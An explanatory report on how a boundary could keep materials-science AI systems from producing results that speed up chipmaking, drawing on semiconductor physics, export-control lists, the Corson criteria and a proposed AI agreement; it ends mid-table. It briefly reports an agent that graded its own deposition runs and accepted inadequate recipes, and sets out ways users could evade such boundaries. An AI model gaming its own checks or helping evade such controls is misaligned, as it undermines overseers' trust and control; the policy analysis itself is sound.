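# Separating compute-relevant results from general physics and materials science in AI systems

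## What a materials AI does and how its results could reach AI chips

A materials AI is an AI system that predicts, designs or explains materials and devices. It may be a specialised physics model or a general language model with access to laboratory software. Researchers use such systems to look for better batteries, solar cells, catalysts and magnets. Some people who worry about advanced AI have also proposed them as a safer way to benefit from the technology. They reason that an AI confined to physics or materials science, and kept away from programming and human psychology, should have fewer ways to cause harm.

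Computer chips complicate the proposal because they are also a product of materials science. A compute-relevant result is a finding that would help someone make more, better or cheaper computer chips. AI developers need enormous numbers of chips, so a materials AI that produced compute-relevant results could speed up AI development without doing any AI research. A boundary is any rule meant to keep a materials AI from contributing to chips, whether it applies to the AI's training data, answers or users. Designing or judging a boundary requires some knowledge of semiconductor physics.

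### Semiconductors and the parts of a chip

Electrons in a solid can have only certain energies, which group into bands. The band gap is the range of forbidden energies between the bands that electrons fill and the next band up. Metals have no gap, insulators have a wide one, and semiconductors such as silicon fall in between, which lets engineers switch a current on and off. Doping adds a few foreign atoms, such as phosphorus in silicon, to supply mobile charges, called carriers. Carrier mobility is the speed at which carriers drift through the material, divided by the electric field that pushes them. A defect is any departure from the perfect crystal, such as a missing atom, and can trap or deflect carriers. The dielectric constant measures how strongly a material polarises in an electric field, and so how much charge a capacitor can store with that material between its plates.

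Density functional theory (DFT) is the standard quantum-mechanical method for computing a material's energy and electronic structure. It works with the electron density, the number of electrons per unit volume at each point, instead of tracking every interaction between electrons. A DFT program starts from a guessed density, computes the forces that this density exerts on an electron, solves for how electrons would arrange themselves under those forces, and repeats with the new density until it stops changing. The computation required rises steeply with the number of atoms. Calculations on a few hundred atoms are routine, but simulating tens of thousands over time is usually impractical.

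Materials matter in almost every part of a chip, but the demands differ:

| Part or step | What it does | What the material needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transistor channel | Carries current when the transistor is on | High carrier mobility, few defects, enough band gap to stop the current when the transistor is off |
| Gate insulator | Separates the channel from the electrode that controls it | High dielectric constant, wide band gap, few charge-trapping defects |
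| Wiring | Carries signals and power between transistors | Low resistance in extremely narrow lines, atoms that stay in place under heavy current |
| Lithography | Prints the circuit pattern with light | Light-sensitive films that respond sharply, durable mirrors and masks |
| Packaging | Connects chips to each other, to power and to cooling | Good heat conduction, strong joints, matched expansion on heating |

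The gate insulator shows how a single number can matter. Its capacitance per unit area is κε₀/d, where κ is the dielectric constant, d is the thickness and ε₀ is a physical constant. A higher capacitance gives the gate better control of the channel. Making the film thinner raises the capacitance, but below a nanometre or two electrons leak through it. Hafnium oxide has a κ of about 20, against 3.9 for silicon dioxide, so a film five times as thick has the same capacitance. Chipmakers adopted hafnium-based insulators in the late 2000s for this reason. However, materials with a high κ tend to have a narrow band gap, which lets current leak in a different way.

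### Three kinds of materials AI

An interatomic potential takes the positions and chemical elements of a set of atoms and returns their total energy and the force on each atom. A simulation program uses the forces to move every atom a tiny distance, then recalculates them, and repeats this millions of times. This method can simulate heat flow, melting and fracture. Most newer potentials are neural networks or similar models that are trained on DFT results and run far faster than DFT.

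Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling an atomistic foundation model is all you need*, compared 128 pretrained potentials on 2,000 semiconductor structures with known DFT answers. They trained small potentials to copy the one with the smallest force errors, and the copies ran up to nearly a thousand times faster. They then used the copies to simulate heat crossing a junction of 79,920 atoms between boron arsenide and gallium nitride. The heat conductance differed by at most 6.6% from the results of equivalent potentials trained directly on DFT. This junction matters for cooling because a boron arsenide base lowers the temperature of hot spots in gallium nitride transistors. Those transistors mostly handle power and radio signals, but processors also have hot spots. General-purpose potentials such as UMA and SevenNet-Omni are each meant to cover most of the periodic table. The output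 of an ordinary interatomic potential does not include electrons, so it cannot provide a band gap or a carrier mobility by itself.

A crystal generator works in the opposite direction. The user specifies a property, and the generator proposes a structure: which elements, where each atom sits, and the shape of the repeating cell. In Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), *Accelerating inverse materials design using generative diffusion models with reinforcement learning*, the starting point is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a crystal over many small steps. Each round of their method, MatInvent, goes as follows:

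1. The diffusion model generates a batch of crystals.
2. An interatomic potential shifts the atoms of each crystal into a low-energy arrangement.
3. A filter discards crystals that are duplicates, already known or probably unstable.
4. DFT or a cheaper method scores a random sample of the survivors on the target property.
5. The best-scoring crystals serve as training examples for the next round.

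Most targets took about 60 rounds and 1,000 property evaluations. They included a band gap of 3.0 electronvolts, a dielectric constant above 80 and a close fit to the atomic spacing of a silicon surface. Chen and colleagues also searched for gate insulators, looking for crystals with both a high dielectric constant and a wide band gap, and they name processors and memory chips as the application. In another run, they used the same method to design permanent magnets from elements with low supply risk. The two runs differ mainly in the scoring function, which any user can write.

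A proposed crystal is far from being a usable material, and some proposals are less novel than they look. *Substitution-Based Analysis of Structural Novelty for Generative Models of Materials* (2026) found that for highly symmetric crystals, current generators do little more than swap elements in known structures, though they showed more potential for low-symmetry crystals.

Language models take questions, papers and data, and return text, code or commands. *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys a shift from models with one fixed task to agents, which are language models that plan, call other software and act on the results. *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (Yanguas-Gil, 2026) describes an agent that operates a reactor for atomic layer deposition (ALD), a method of growing a film one atomic layer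 at a time that is used in chips and many other products. The model writes a command in a fixed format, a translation layer passes it to the software that runs the reactor, and the outcome can go back to the model, which chooses the next step. A researcher could ask in ordinary English for a film of a given thickness and refractive index.

*Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) applies a similar idea to sputtering, which builds up a film by knocking atoms off a target. A language model wrote the recipes, and the mirrors were checked with X-ray reflectivity measurements. The paper also mentions a less successful case in which an agent ran a simulated ALD process, graded its own success and could settle on recipes that did not fully cover the surface.

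### How good general models already are at physics

A laboratory that wants a language model for materials work can use an existing one instead of training its own. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each with an answer that is easy to check and hard to guess. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to run code, solved 49 of them at an average cost under $3. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the best open-weight model in the comparison, solved 27. In several cases, Chandra and colleagues first marked an Astra answer wrong, then found that the error was in the human solution.

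Four linked problems in the set are ordinary materials science. The agent had to write a DFT program from scratch, beginning with single atoms of boron and magnesium, and finally run it on a crystal that appears in no public database. Astra solved all four. Cutting off web access made little difference overall, with Astra and Opus each still solving 46 of the 50 problems. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature, so disconnecting a model from the internet does not remove that knowledge.

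Somebody else had chosen and set up these calculations. AI agents do much worse at open-ended research. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 56 projects from physicists' own research, with only the kind of brief that a supervisor might give at the start. The agents had to find a method, get the right numbers and write a paper. Opus 5.5 passed 27.4% of its attempts and Astra 23.2%. Physicists who reviewed Astra's failed attempts blamed loose reasoning in 48% of them and poor intuition in 34%, and found comparatively few outright physics mistakes. These results offer limited reassurance about chips, because an engineer at a chip company usually has the question already and needs someone to do the calculation.

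### Proposals to confine an AI to science

The idea of making AI safer by limiting what it learns predates today's language models. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) proposed "knowledge metering", which starts with a system that can learn but has almost no knowledge, and then controls what information it receives. This would produce a set of narrow specialists. He warned that people could combine safe components into risky systems. His examples of useful specialists include "computer architects", so narrowness in his sense would not stop an AI from contributing to computing.

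The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described a version called STEM AI in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to check that it considers nothing else. The main attraction is that a model with no understanding of humans should be much worse at deceiving them. Hubinger warned that the model might build other models that do think about the outside world. It also could not help with alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, because that involves thinking about people. His concern relevant to chips was that technology from a STEM AI could make advanced AI much easier to build without making it any more likely to be aligned.

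A more recent and much more reluctant version comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants frontier AI development to stop. *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* (September 2025) asks how a single international project might extract medical benefits from AI if it had to try. A weak AI would first translate research papers into bare medical and physical facts, and a second AI would learn only from those facts, because the papers themselves reveal too much about the people who wrote them. The project would stop at the first warning sign. MIRI expects even this to be extremely dangerous, because an AI that keeps getting better at medicine eventually gets better at thinking in general.

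In the note, MIRI also guesses which subjects make an AI dangerous sooner: programming, computer science, AI research, human psychology, the prediction of individual people, game theory and decision theory. MIRI says the full list is long, but names neither computer hardware nor semiconductor science. That omission makes sense because MIRI was asking what an AI might do with its own knowledge. But a developer who used the list to decide what to exclude would leave out programming textbooks and keep the physics of transistors.

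### The indirect route from a material to a stronger AI

The route that Hubinger's worry points to has four steps:

1. A materials AI helps someone find a compute-relevant result, such as a better gate insulator or a base that draws heat out of a processor faster.
2. A chipmaker works the result into its manufacturing, and its chips become faster, cheaper or less power-hungry.
3. AI developers buy the chips and get more computing power for the same money and electricity.
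4. The developers use that power to train larger models, run more experiments or run more copies of the models they have, and AI elsewhere gets stronger.

The materials AI takes part only in the first step. It needs no goals, no model of people and no knowledge of AI. An interatomic potential has none of these, yet an engineer can use it to choose a heat spreader. Transparency tools would correctly find nothing wrong inside the model, since the risk lies in what other people do with the result. None of the people involved need bad intentions either, because making better chips is a chipmaker's normal business.

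Periodic Labs, a materials-AI company whose founders came from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, is already working with a chipmaker. In a blog post quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), its staff say they are training custom agents for a semiconductor manufacturer whose chips have trouble shedding heat. According to Datamation's *Periodic Labs Powers Up for 'Scientific AI Advances'*, a key target of the company is superconductors that work at higher temperatures, and it also hopes to speed up nuclear fusion and Moore's Law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Its research programme therefore spans fields that a boundary between compute-relevant results and general science would have to separate.

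The second step, process integration, is probably the slowest. It means making hundreds of manufacturing steps work together on one chip at an acceptable yield, and a new material can upset many of them. As Yanguas-Gil notes, contamination or a low yield can carry through several steps before anyone detects it. Matforge, a start-up backed by Y Combinator, says that finding a new material now takes more than ten years of laboratory work and that it wants to cut this to months with AI agents. This is a promotional claim, and faster discovery would not by itself shorten the factory work that follows. How much a boundary achieves therefore depends on the kind of result it stops. A new channel material might not reach AI chips until well into the 2030s, but a better heat spreader could arrive much earlier because it is added after the transistors are finished.

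## Deciding which results count as compute-relevant

The definition of a compute-relevant result establishes the boundary's purpose, but it does not settle individual cases, because almost any finding about a solid might someday help a chipmaker slightly. A workable boundary needs a narrower test that gives two people the same answer when they apply it to the same result.

A designer could test for the material, a measured property, the structure or device, the manufacturing step, or the stated purpose. Each kind of test has many possible versions, and these simple ones are enough to show the typical mistakes:

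- **Material test:** block any result about a material on a fixed list. The example list has silicon, germanium, gallium nitride, hafnium oxide, alumina (aluminium oxide), copper, tungsten, ruthenium and the tin compounds in light-sensitive films.
- **Property test:** block any result that reports a value in a set range. The example has four ranges: a dielectric constant above 15 with a band gap above 4 electronvolts; fewer than 10¹² charge traps per square centimetre per electronvolt where a film meets silicon; a resistivity below 50 microohm-centimetres in a wire or film thinner than 10 nanometres; and a useful response to light with a wavelength between 1 and 15 nanometres.
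- **Structure test:** block any result about a part of a chip, such as a transistor, a memory cell or the wiring.
- **Step test:** block any result about how to carry out a manufacturing step that chip factories use, such as ALD, etching or lithography.
- **Purpose test:** block any result if the user gives chipmaking as the aim.

### The tests applied to eight results

The eight results below are invented, but each resembles ordinary work in its field.

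1. A calculation predicts a form of hafnium oxide with a high permittivity (another name for the dielectric constant). The value is 30 and the band gap is 5.5 electronvolts. The user mentions capacitors.
2. A calculation gives the energy needed to create each kind of defect in gallium nitride, for a maker of LEDs.
3. An ALD recipe produces an alumina film that stops a silicon solar cell from losing carriers at its surface.
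4. A calculation shows that a new metallic compound keeps a resistivity of 30 microohm-centimetres in wires 5 nanometres wide. The user wants it for chip wiring.
5. A simulation follows lithium ions through the thin layer that forms between a battery's electrode and its electrolyte.
6. A copper powder speeds up the conversion of carbon dioxide into fuel.
7. A gas sensor uses a MXene, a sheet of metal carbide or nitride a few atoms thick. The sheet is the channel of a transistor, and gas molecules change the current through it.
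8. A new tin-based resist, the light-sensitive film in lithography, works with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, which prints the finest chip patterns at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres.

A good boundary would block the oxide, the thin-wire metal and the resist, and let the other five through.

| Result | Compute-relevant? | Material | Property | Structure | Step | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
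| High-permittivity oxide | Yes | Blocks | Blocks | Wrongly passes | Wrongly passes | Wrongly passes |
| Gallium nitride defects | No | Wrongly blocks | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Alumina solar film | No | Wrongly blocks | Wrongly blocks | Passes | Wrongly blocks | Passes |
| Thin-wire metal | Yes | Wrongly passes | Blocks | Blocks | Wrongly passes | Blocks |
| Battery layer | No | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
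| Copper catalyst | No | Wrongly blocks | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| MXene gas sensor | No | Passes | Passes | Wrongly blocks | Passes | Passes |
| EUV resist | Yes | Blocks | Blocks | Wrongly passes | Blocks | Blocks |

The material test misclassifies four results, more than any other test. Most chip materials have other uses, so it wrongly flags the gallium nitride calculation, the solar film and the catalyst. It also misses the thin-wire metal, because nobody has put that compound in a chip yet. This is a serious weakness in a rule for a materials AI, since crystal generators are designed to propose unfamiliar compounds.

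The property test makes only one mistake. Solar cells and transistors both need few charge traps where an insulator meets silicon, so the same range describes a good solar coating and a good gate insulator. However, it is easy to pick ranges that fit eight known results. These four leave out thermal conductivity, for example, so the test would miss the boron arsenide heat spreader described earlier. The test also needs a property value to check, so a user could avoid it by asking only for the oxide's crystal structure, then calculating the dielectric constant with an ordinary DFT program.

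The structure test catches the thin-wire metal but misses the oxide, a crystal that nobody has yet built into anything. It also misses the resist, because manufacturers strip it away after printing the pattern and it is never part of the finished chip. It wrongly blocks the gas sensor, which is a transistor but does no computing.

The step test has the opposite bias. It catches the resist but misses both calculated materials, because neither comes with a recipe. It also blocks the solar film, since solar factories and chip factories both use ALD. A very literal reader might block the MXene too, because laboratories usually make MXenes by etching another compound.

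The purpose test makes only one mistake, but its results depend on what users choose to disclose. The oxide gets through because its user says it is for capacitors, which may be true. The user with the thin-wire metal could have described it as a coating for flexible displays. The resist is harder to disguise because EUV light has few other industrial uses.

Two of the "no" answers in the table are debatable. Gallium nitride transistors can convert power in data centres, and a more efficient converter leaves more electricity for the processors. This gives an AI developer more computing power without making chips better or cheaper. If a designer counts this as compute-relevant, the material test was right to block the defect calculation, and each of the other four tests made one more mistake. The alumina film is debatable because chipmakers also use alumina, although a recipe tuned for solar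 cells probably adds little to what they already know. A usable definition has to specify how much help counts and how direct it must be.

Combining tests helps, but no simple count of failed tests sorts all eight results correctly. If the boundary blocks any result that fails at least two of the five tests, it stops all three chip results, and the only error is that it also blocks the alumina film. Raising the requirement to three would still block the film, which fails three tests, and would let through the oxide, a chip result that fails only two.

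### Drafting examples from US export lists

Export-control officials have faced similar drafting problems for decades. US export lists are useful here only as examples of wording, because their purpose is to keep certain goods and know-how away from certain countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, maintains the main list for civilian technology. The entries below follow that list, *The Commerce Control List* in the Code of Federal Regulations, as it stood on August 12, 2026. In a code such as 3B001, the 3 means electronics and the B means production equipment; C, D and E mean materials, software and know-how.

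Entry 3B001.a.1 sets a numerical threshold for epitaxial growth equipment, which grows a film whose crystal pattern continues that of the surface underneath. The equipment must be able to deposit a layer of a material other than silicon, with a thickness uniform to within ±2.5% over at least 75 millimetres. Anyone with the right instrument can check this. However, LEDs and lasers also need uniform layers, so the threshold measures quality and indicates little about use. The exemption for silicon also leaves a gap, which BIS partly fills with a separate entry for silicon equipment that has a cleaning chamber and can work at or below 685 °C.

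Numerical limits written for one purpose are also hard to reuse for another. Entry 3B001.d.19 covers certain equipment for depositing insulators with a dielectric constant above 40 in holes more than 200 times as deep as they are wide. A second entry with weaker controls sets the limits at a dielectric constant of 35 and a depth of 50 times the width. Holes of this shape are typical of memory chips. A designer who used either dielectric constant as the boundary for an AI system would let through the oxide in the table, and even the ordinary hafnium oxide already in processors. If the limit of 40 were published, the user of a crystal generator could also avoid it by asking for a material with a dielectric constant of 39.

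BIS added gallium oxide and diamond to the list in August 2022. Both have very wide band gaps, so devices made from them can withstand higher voltages and temperatures than silicon devices. This matters more for power electronics and radar than for computing. The current text controls these materials only in certain forms. Entry 3C005 covers wafers, ingots and similar pieces with a resistivity above 10,000 ohm-centimetres at 20 °C. Entry 3C006 covers those wafers once they carry an epitaxial layer, and 3C001 covers wafers with several stacked layers. So even a rule that appears to be about materials can depend on the material's form and resistivity. Entry 3E001 also controls the know-how for developing or producing these items. It is the closest parallel to a boundary on a materials AI's answers, because those answers are also information.

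Entry 3C001 also shows how a drafter can separate two uses of one material. It covers layered wafers of gallium and indium compounds, but exempts many that contain a p-type layer, meaning one doped to carry positive charge. The exemption does not apply if that layer lies between two n-type layers, which carry negative charge. LEDs normally have their p-type layer on top, so LED wafers are exempt, while wafers for some kinds of transistor are not. A similar exception could exempt the gas sensor in the table if someone could identify a structural difference between sensor transistors and computing ones.

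A rule can define what it covers by function. Entry 3D003 covers software for designing the patterns on EUV masks, the templates that shape the light in lithography. The software must perform "computational lithography", which the list defines as using computer models to predict, correct, optimise and verify how the process forms an image. The definition names no algorithm, so a neural network can qualify as easily as a conventional simulation. Software for longer-wavelength masks has a separate entry with slightly different wording. A designer could write a comparable rule for a materials AI by blocking predictions of how a resist responds to EUV light. That rule would cover the resist in the table whatever its composition. A rule for the oxide is much harder to write, because a high dielectric constant is useful for several functions and the discoverer does not have to pick one.

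Many entries, including 3D003, apply only to items that are "specially designed" for some purpose. In practice, whether an item qualifies depends largely on its properties and uses rather than on the designer's intent. BIS's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014, updated 2016) describe a procedure of "catch" and "release". The first catch covers any item whose properties are "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled performance, a criterion that BIS's *"Specially Designed" Decision Tool* helps exporters apply. A broader catch covers parts, accessories and software, but the release stage excludes some of these. It always excludes screws and bolts. It also excludes any part with the same function and performance as one in an ordinary product already in production, "regardless of the original design intent". Materials have no release stage, so the "peculiarly responsible" criterion alone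 decides their status.

A release clause would fix the case that counting failed tests could not. The boundary would block any result that fails at least two tests, unless a product other than a chip already uses the same material with the same performance. Solar manufacturers already use alumina films, so the third result would be released. The oxide, the thin-wire metal and the resist would stay blocked, and all eight outcomes would be correct. This is weak evidence for the rule, because the eight answers were known in advance. The rule would also release a valuable chip material as soon as a sensor company adopted it. A program applying the rule would need reliable information about what factories around the world are making.

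Even specialists get the wording of technical rules wrong at first. In October 2022 BIS introduced new controls on chipmaking equipment, and companies soon sent corrections. BIS (2023) reports that one commenter noticed that an entry on cobalt electroplating missed electroless plating, which deposits the metal without an external electric current. BIS added it, along with a note limiting the entry to equipment for semiconductor wafers. Another entry covered equipment "capable of" filling tiny gaps with cobalt or tungsten. A commenter said that chipmakers had used such tungsten equipment for older generations of chips for more than two decades. BIS narrowed the tungsten part and dropped "capable of", and the current entry covers equipment "designed for" the processes it names.

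The phrases "capable of" and "designed for" do not transfer well to general-purpose AI. A strong language model can help with almost any deposition recipe, so a rule covering models "capable of" such help would block the whole model. A rule covering models "designed for" it might never apply, because the developers did not design the model for deposition recipes in particular. Rules for such models have to apply to individual answers or uses.

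### Published research and the Corson criteria

US export rules make a large exception for open science. Under section 734.8 of the regulations, BIS's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, such technology and software are outside the rules if the researchers intend to publish them. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* add that this intention is enough even if no journal accepts the paper. The exception ends when someone decides to keep the results restricted or proprietary, according to a note in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), so a university's calculation of the thin-wire metal could become subject to controls with no change in its content.

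This exception makes sense for export control, because a government gains little by restricting information that foreign companies can read in a journal. But it would make a boundary on a materials AI ineffective. A published recipe for a better resist helps chipmakers at least as much as a secret one, and any user could qualify for the exception by promising to publish. Users could get all eight results in the table from the AI this way.

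The US preference for openness owes much to a panel of the National Academy of Sciences that reported in 1982. Its chair was Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell University. Officials at the time worried that the Soviet Union was acquiring American technology through open research. The panel, in *Scientific Communication and National Security*, recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless it involved a technology that met all four of these criteria:

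1. The technology is developing rapidly, and the time from basic science to application is short.
2. It has identifiable direct military applications, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
3. Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
4. The United States is the only source of information about it, or the other friendly countries that have it protect it equally well.

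People later summarised this approach as building high fences around narrow areas. For work that met the criteria but did not justify secrecy, the panel suggested milder conditions in research contracts. Under one of these, researchers would have had to send certain manuscripts to the funding agency and the publisher at the same time, and the agency would have had 60 days to ask for changes. A presidential directive in 1985 made openness the general policy for fundamental research.

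The criteria apply to chips if we substitute chipmaking for Soviet military power. The resist then meets the first three, because it belongs to a production technique and a manufacturer could test it fairly soon. The oxide and the thin-wire metal probably fail the first, because turning a calculation into a working chip takes years of process integration. The gallium nitride, battery, catalyst and sensor results fail the third. The alumina film involves a production technique but would offer chipmakers little new.

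Applied this way, the Corson criteria would block one result out of eight and do almost no damage to other science, but they would let through two discoveries that might matter a great deal in ten years. Whether that is acceptable depends on how long the boundary has to work. A developer who wants to slow AI for two or three years could reasonably ignore new gate insulators, but a treaty meant to last for decades would have to cover them.

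Taken literally, the fourth criterion would exempt almost everything a materials AI produces. General models that anyone can rent already do hard physics calculations, so a single materials AI will rarely be the only source of a result. A designer might still keep a weaker version of the criterion and ask how much sooner chipmakers would get the result with the AI's help.

### Hardware research in a proposed AI agreement

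Export controls and the Corson criteria both deal with rival countries, but an agreement drafted by MIRI would restrict research specifically because it makes AI stronger. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China halt progress towards AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The agreement would limit large training runs and track AI chips. Article VIII would also restrict some research, including "advancements in the fabrication of AI-relevant chips or chip components" and the design of faster or more efficient AI chips.

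The next paragraph of Article VIII permits and encourages AI research for specific applications, and gives materials science as an example. A materials AI that discovers a better gate insulator seems to fall under both provisions. The permission covers only work that "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". A better gate insulator would advance them only indirectly, if at all, by improving chips. The draft does not settle whether indirect contributions count.

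Under the draft, a Research Controls division would make that decision. It would answer researchers' questions, sort restricted research into monitored and prohibited categories, and revise the definitions as technology changes, which would let it correct mistakes like those BIS made with cobalt and tungsten. However, a materials AI can produce thousands of candidate compounds in a day, too many for a committee to rule on individually, so developers would still need a test that a program could apply. A parallel draft, also called *Article VIII*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has the same two hardware clauses but no permission for materials science, so it would restrict the gate insulator more clearly.

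The reasons for the hardware clauses affect which results matter most. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives the general reason, which is that better hardware makes it easier to train a dangerous AI. The notes to the 2025 draft add two reasons about enforcement. Inspectors can track AI chips largely because advanced chips are complicated to make and are made in few places, so research into making untracked chips would be especially harmful. More efficient chips also use less electricity for the same work, which makes a secret data centre easier to hide.

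If enforcement is the main concern, the eight results need a different ranking. A better EUV resist helps only the few companies that own EUV machines, and inspectors could easily find those companies. A cheap way to print fine patterns without EUV equipment would be much more dangerous, even if the resulting chips were somewhat worse. None of the five tests would reliably distinguish these two cases, and the step test, for example, would block both.

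The draft also takes the opposite approach to publication from US export law. Countries that signed it could not assist prohibited research by publishing or teaching it. Scher and colleagues hope the research restrictions can have "negligible collateral damage outside of AI". That is plausible for research on training algorithms, but less so for chip components if the term includes insulators and wiring, because a solar-cell coating would count as compute-relevant under many of the simple tests above.

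*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) treats the choice of what to restrict as outside its scope, and lists AI chip design only as a potential candidate. It describes 28 ways to check compliance. In one that doesn't require classifying research, inspectors would examine chip designs, or take finished chips apart, to see whether performance was still improving in the ways that matter for AI. This is feasible because only a handful of companies make the most advanced chips. These inspections would come too late to stop a materials AI from giving a particular answer. But if the teardowns also identified new materials, they would show which kinds of results had reached chips, and the designer of a boundary could use that record to correct its lists and thresholds.

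## What chips share with solar cells, batteries, catalysts and sensors

How much science a boundary destroys depends on how much chipmaking has in common with the fields around it. A retained field is a field close to the blocked one in which the designer wants the AI to stay useful. For a materials AI, the obvious candidates are solar cells, sensors, catalysts and batteries. Each can overlap with chips in theory, in materials or in manufacturing methods:

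| Field | Theory in common with chips | Materials in common | Methods in common | Overall overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solar cells | Band gaps, doping, defects, carrier movement | Silicon, gallium arsenide, alumina, silicon nitride | Crystal growth, doping, ALD | Large |
| Sensors | Transistor physics, for electronic sensors | Silicon, metal oxides | Lithography, etching, thin films | Very large for camera sensors, small for many others |
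| Catalysts | Reactions between gases and surfaces | Ruthenium, copper, cobalt, alumina | ALD | Moderate |
| Batteries | Defects, movement of atoms through solids | Copper, cobalt and silicon, in different forms | A few coating methods | Small |

**Solar cells.** Light striking a solar cell lifts an electron across the band gap and leaves a hole, a missing electron that behaves like a positive charge. The electric field at the junction between p-type and n-type material then pulls the two apart. Transistors contain similar junctions, and engineers in both fields need to know a material's band gap, its carrier mobility, how well it can be doped and which defects form in it. A model that can answer these questions about a solar material can usually answer them about a transistor channel.

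Chips and solar cells have less in common in their materials than in their theory. Most solar panels use silicon, but many researchers study light absorbers that have no role in processors, such as perovskite crystals and the copper compound Cu₂ZnSnS₄. A boundary around compute-relevant results could exclude most of that work. Research on silicon surfaces and thin insulating films would be much harder to classify, because they matter in both industries.

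**Sensors.** Factories make camera sensors from silicon wafers with the same lithography and etching they use for processors, so almost any improvement carries over. A simple gas sensor may be just a heated film of tin oxide whose resistance changes when gas molecules stick to it, but there is still some overlap with chips because tin oxide is an oxide semiconductor. Semiconductor Engineering's *Machine Learning Tools Accelerate Materials Discovery* lists finding oxide semiconductors with good mobility for the wiring layers above the transistors as one of several open materials problems in chipmaking. Other materials connect the retained fields without involving processors much. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review gives the example of quantum dots, tiny light-emitting crystals used in displays, solar cells and chemical sensors.

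**Catalysts.** A catalyst holds molecules on its surface just strongly enough for them to react. Atomic layer deposition (ALD) relies on similar chemistry. The reactor admits one gas, which reacts with the surface until no reactive sites remain, then flushes it out and admits another. According to *A Short History of Atomic Layer Deposition* (Puurunen, 2014), Microchemistry, a Finnish company developing ALD, took up catalyst research in the late 1980s. The work brought the company its first chemists, produced several doctoral theses and greatly improved its understanding of ALD's surface reactions. Within a few years the company was offering ALD to chipmakers. A boundary that included only semiconductor materials would have excluded this catalyst research.

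**Batteries.** A battery works by moving ions, usually lithium, between its electrodes. Chipmakers try to keep lithium out of their factories, because mobile ions in a gate insulator change the voltage at which a transistor switches on. Both devices contain copper, but batteries use it as foil and chips use it as wires a few nanometres wide. The two fields have more theory in common than materials. Both can use the same program, based on DFT or an interatomic potential, to calculate the energy barrier that an atom must cross to reach the next site in a solid. Battery researchers want a low barrier so that lithium moves quickly, while chip engineers want a high one so that copper stays in the wiring.

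Some of the overlap comes from general-purpose data. Semiconductor Engineering describes the search for new chip materials as a funnel that narrows many candidates to a few. Geoffrey Pourtois of imec, a chip research centre in Belgium, told the magazine that large libraries of computed properties such as the Materials Project support the first round of screening. These libraries cover compounds of every kind, and battery and catalyst researchers use them too. Experiments become more important as a material approaches process integration, so the overlap is widest at the start of the search, where today's materials AIs are also most useful.

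### Patent citations between the fields

Patent citations offer a rough measure of how much each field contributes to semiconductors, because an inventor who cites an earlier patent has probably built on it. *Knowledge spillovers from renewable energy technologies* (Noailly and Shestalova, 2013) traced which later patents cited energy patents filed in 17 European countries between 1978 and 2006. Citations in this direction are the ones that matter for separating compute-relevant results from general physics and materials science, because they follow knowledge from solar cells and batteries into other industries.

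| | Solar | Batteries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Citations from the same technology | 62% | 59% |
| Semiconductor patents' share of citations from outside power generation | 13% | 2% |
| Semiconductor patents' share of all citations (estimate) | about 5% | under 1% |

The last row is the semiconductor share multiplied by the proportion of citations from outside power generation. Semiconductors accounted for the most outside citations of solar patents, ahead of civil engineering and heating equipment. For batteries, 61% of the outside citations came from electrical machinery.

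The real difference between solar cells and batteries is probably larger, because Noailly and Shestalova counted rooftop heat collectors and solar dryers as solar technology, and these have almost nothing to offer a chipmaker. But their semiconductor category includes LEDs and power electronics, so only part of the 5% is relevant to processors. Patent examiners also add citations that the inventor never saw, and chipmakers keep many manufacturing recipes secret instead of patenting them. The study does not cover catalysts or sensors.

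The solar-cell patent codes in the study belong to H01L, the class for semiconductor devices, while the battery codes belong to H01M. A designer who defined chip technology as H01L would therefore block solar cells too. The 13% figure does not have this problem, because Noailly and Shestalova removed solar patents before counting semiconductor ones.

Repeating the count on recent patents, with processors and memory separated from LEDs, would give a designer a better ranking of the retained fields. It would not measure leakage, the share of the AI's benefit to chipmaking that remains despite the boundary, because a citation count gives a minor improvement the same weight as a breakthrough, and knowledge often reaches chipmakers through papers, staff and equipment.

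### One defect in a solar cell and in a transistor

Defect calculations show how closely the theory overlaps. Wang, Mosquera-Lois and Walsh (2026), in *Multi-fidelity Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials for Charged Point Defects*, note that defects govern key processes in semiconductors, solar cells, solid electrolytes and catalysts. The central quantity is the formation energy, which is the energy needed to create the defect. *Density functional study of native point defects in CaO* (2026) gives the standard formula, here in slightly simplified notation:

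E(q) = Eₜₒₜ(q) − Eₕₒₛₜ − Σ nᵢμᵢ + qε + Δ(q)

The defect has charge q, in units of the proton's charge. The table below applies the formula to a hypothetical impurity atom that replaces one silicon atom in a crystal. Energies are in electronvolts, measured from the top of the valence band, the highest band that electrons fill.

| Term | Meaning | Neutral (q = 0) | Charged (q = +1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
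| Eₜₒₜ(q) − Eₕₒₛₜ | Energy of a block of crystal with the defect, minus the energy of the same block without it | 1.8 | 1.2 |
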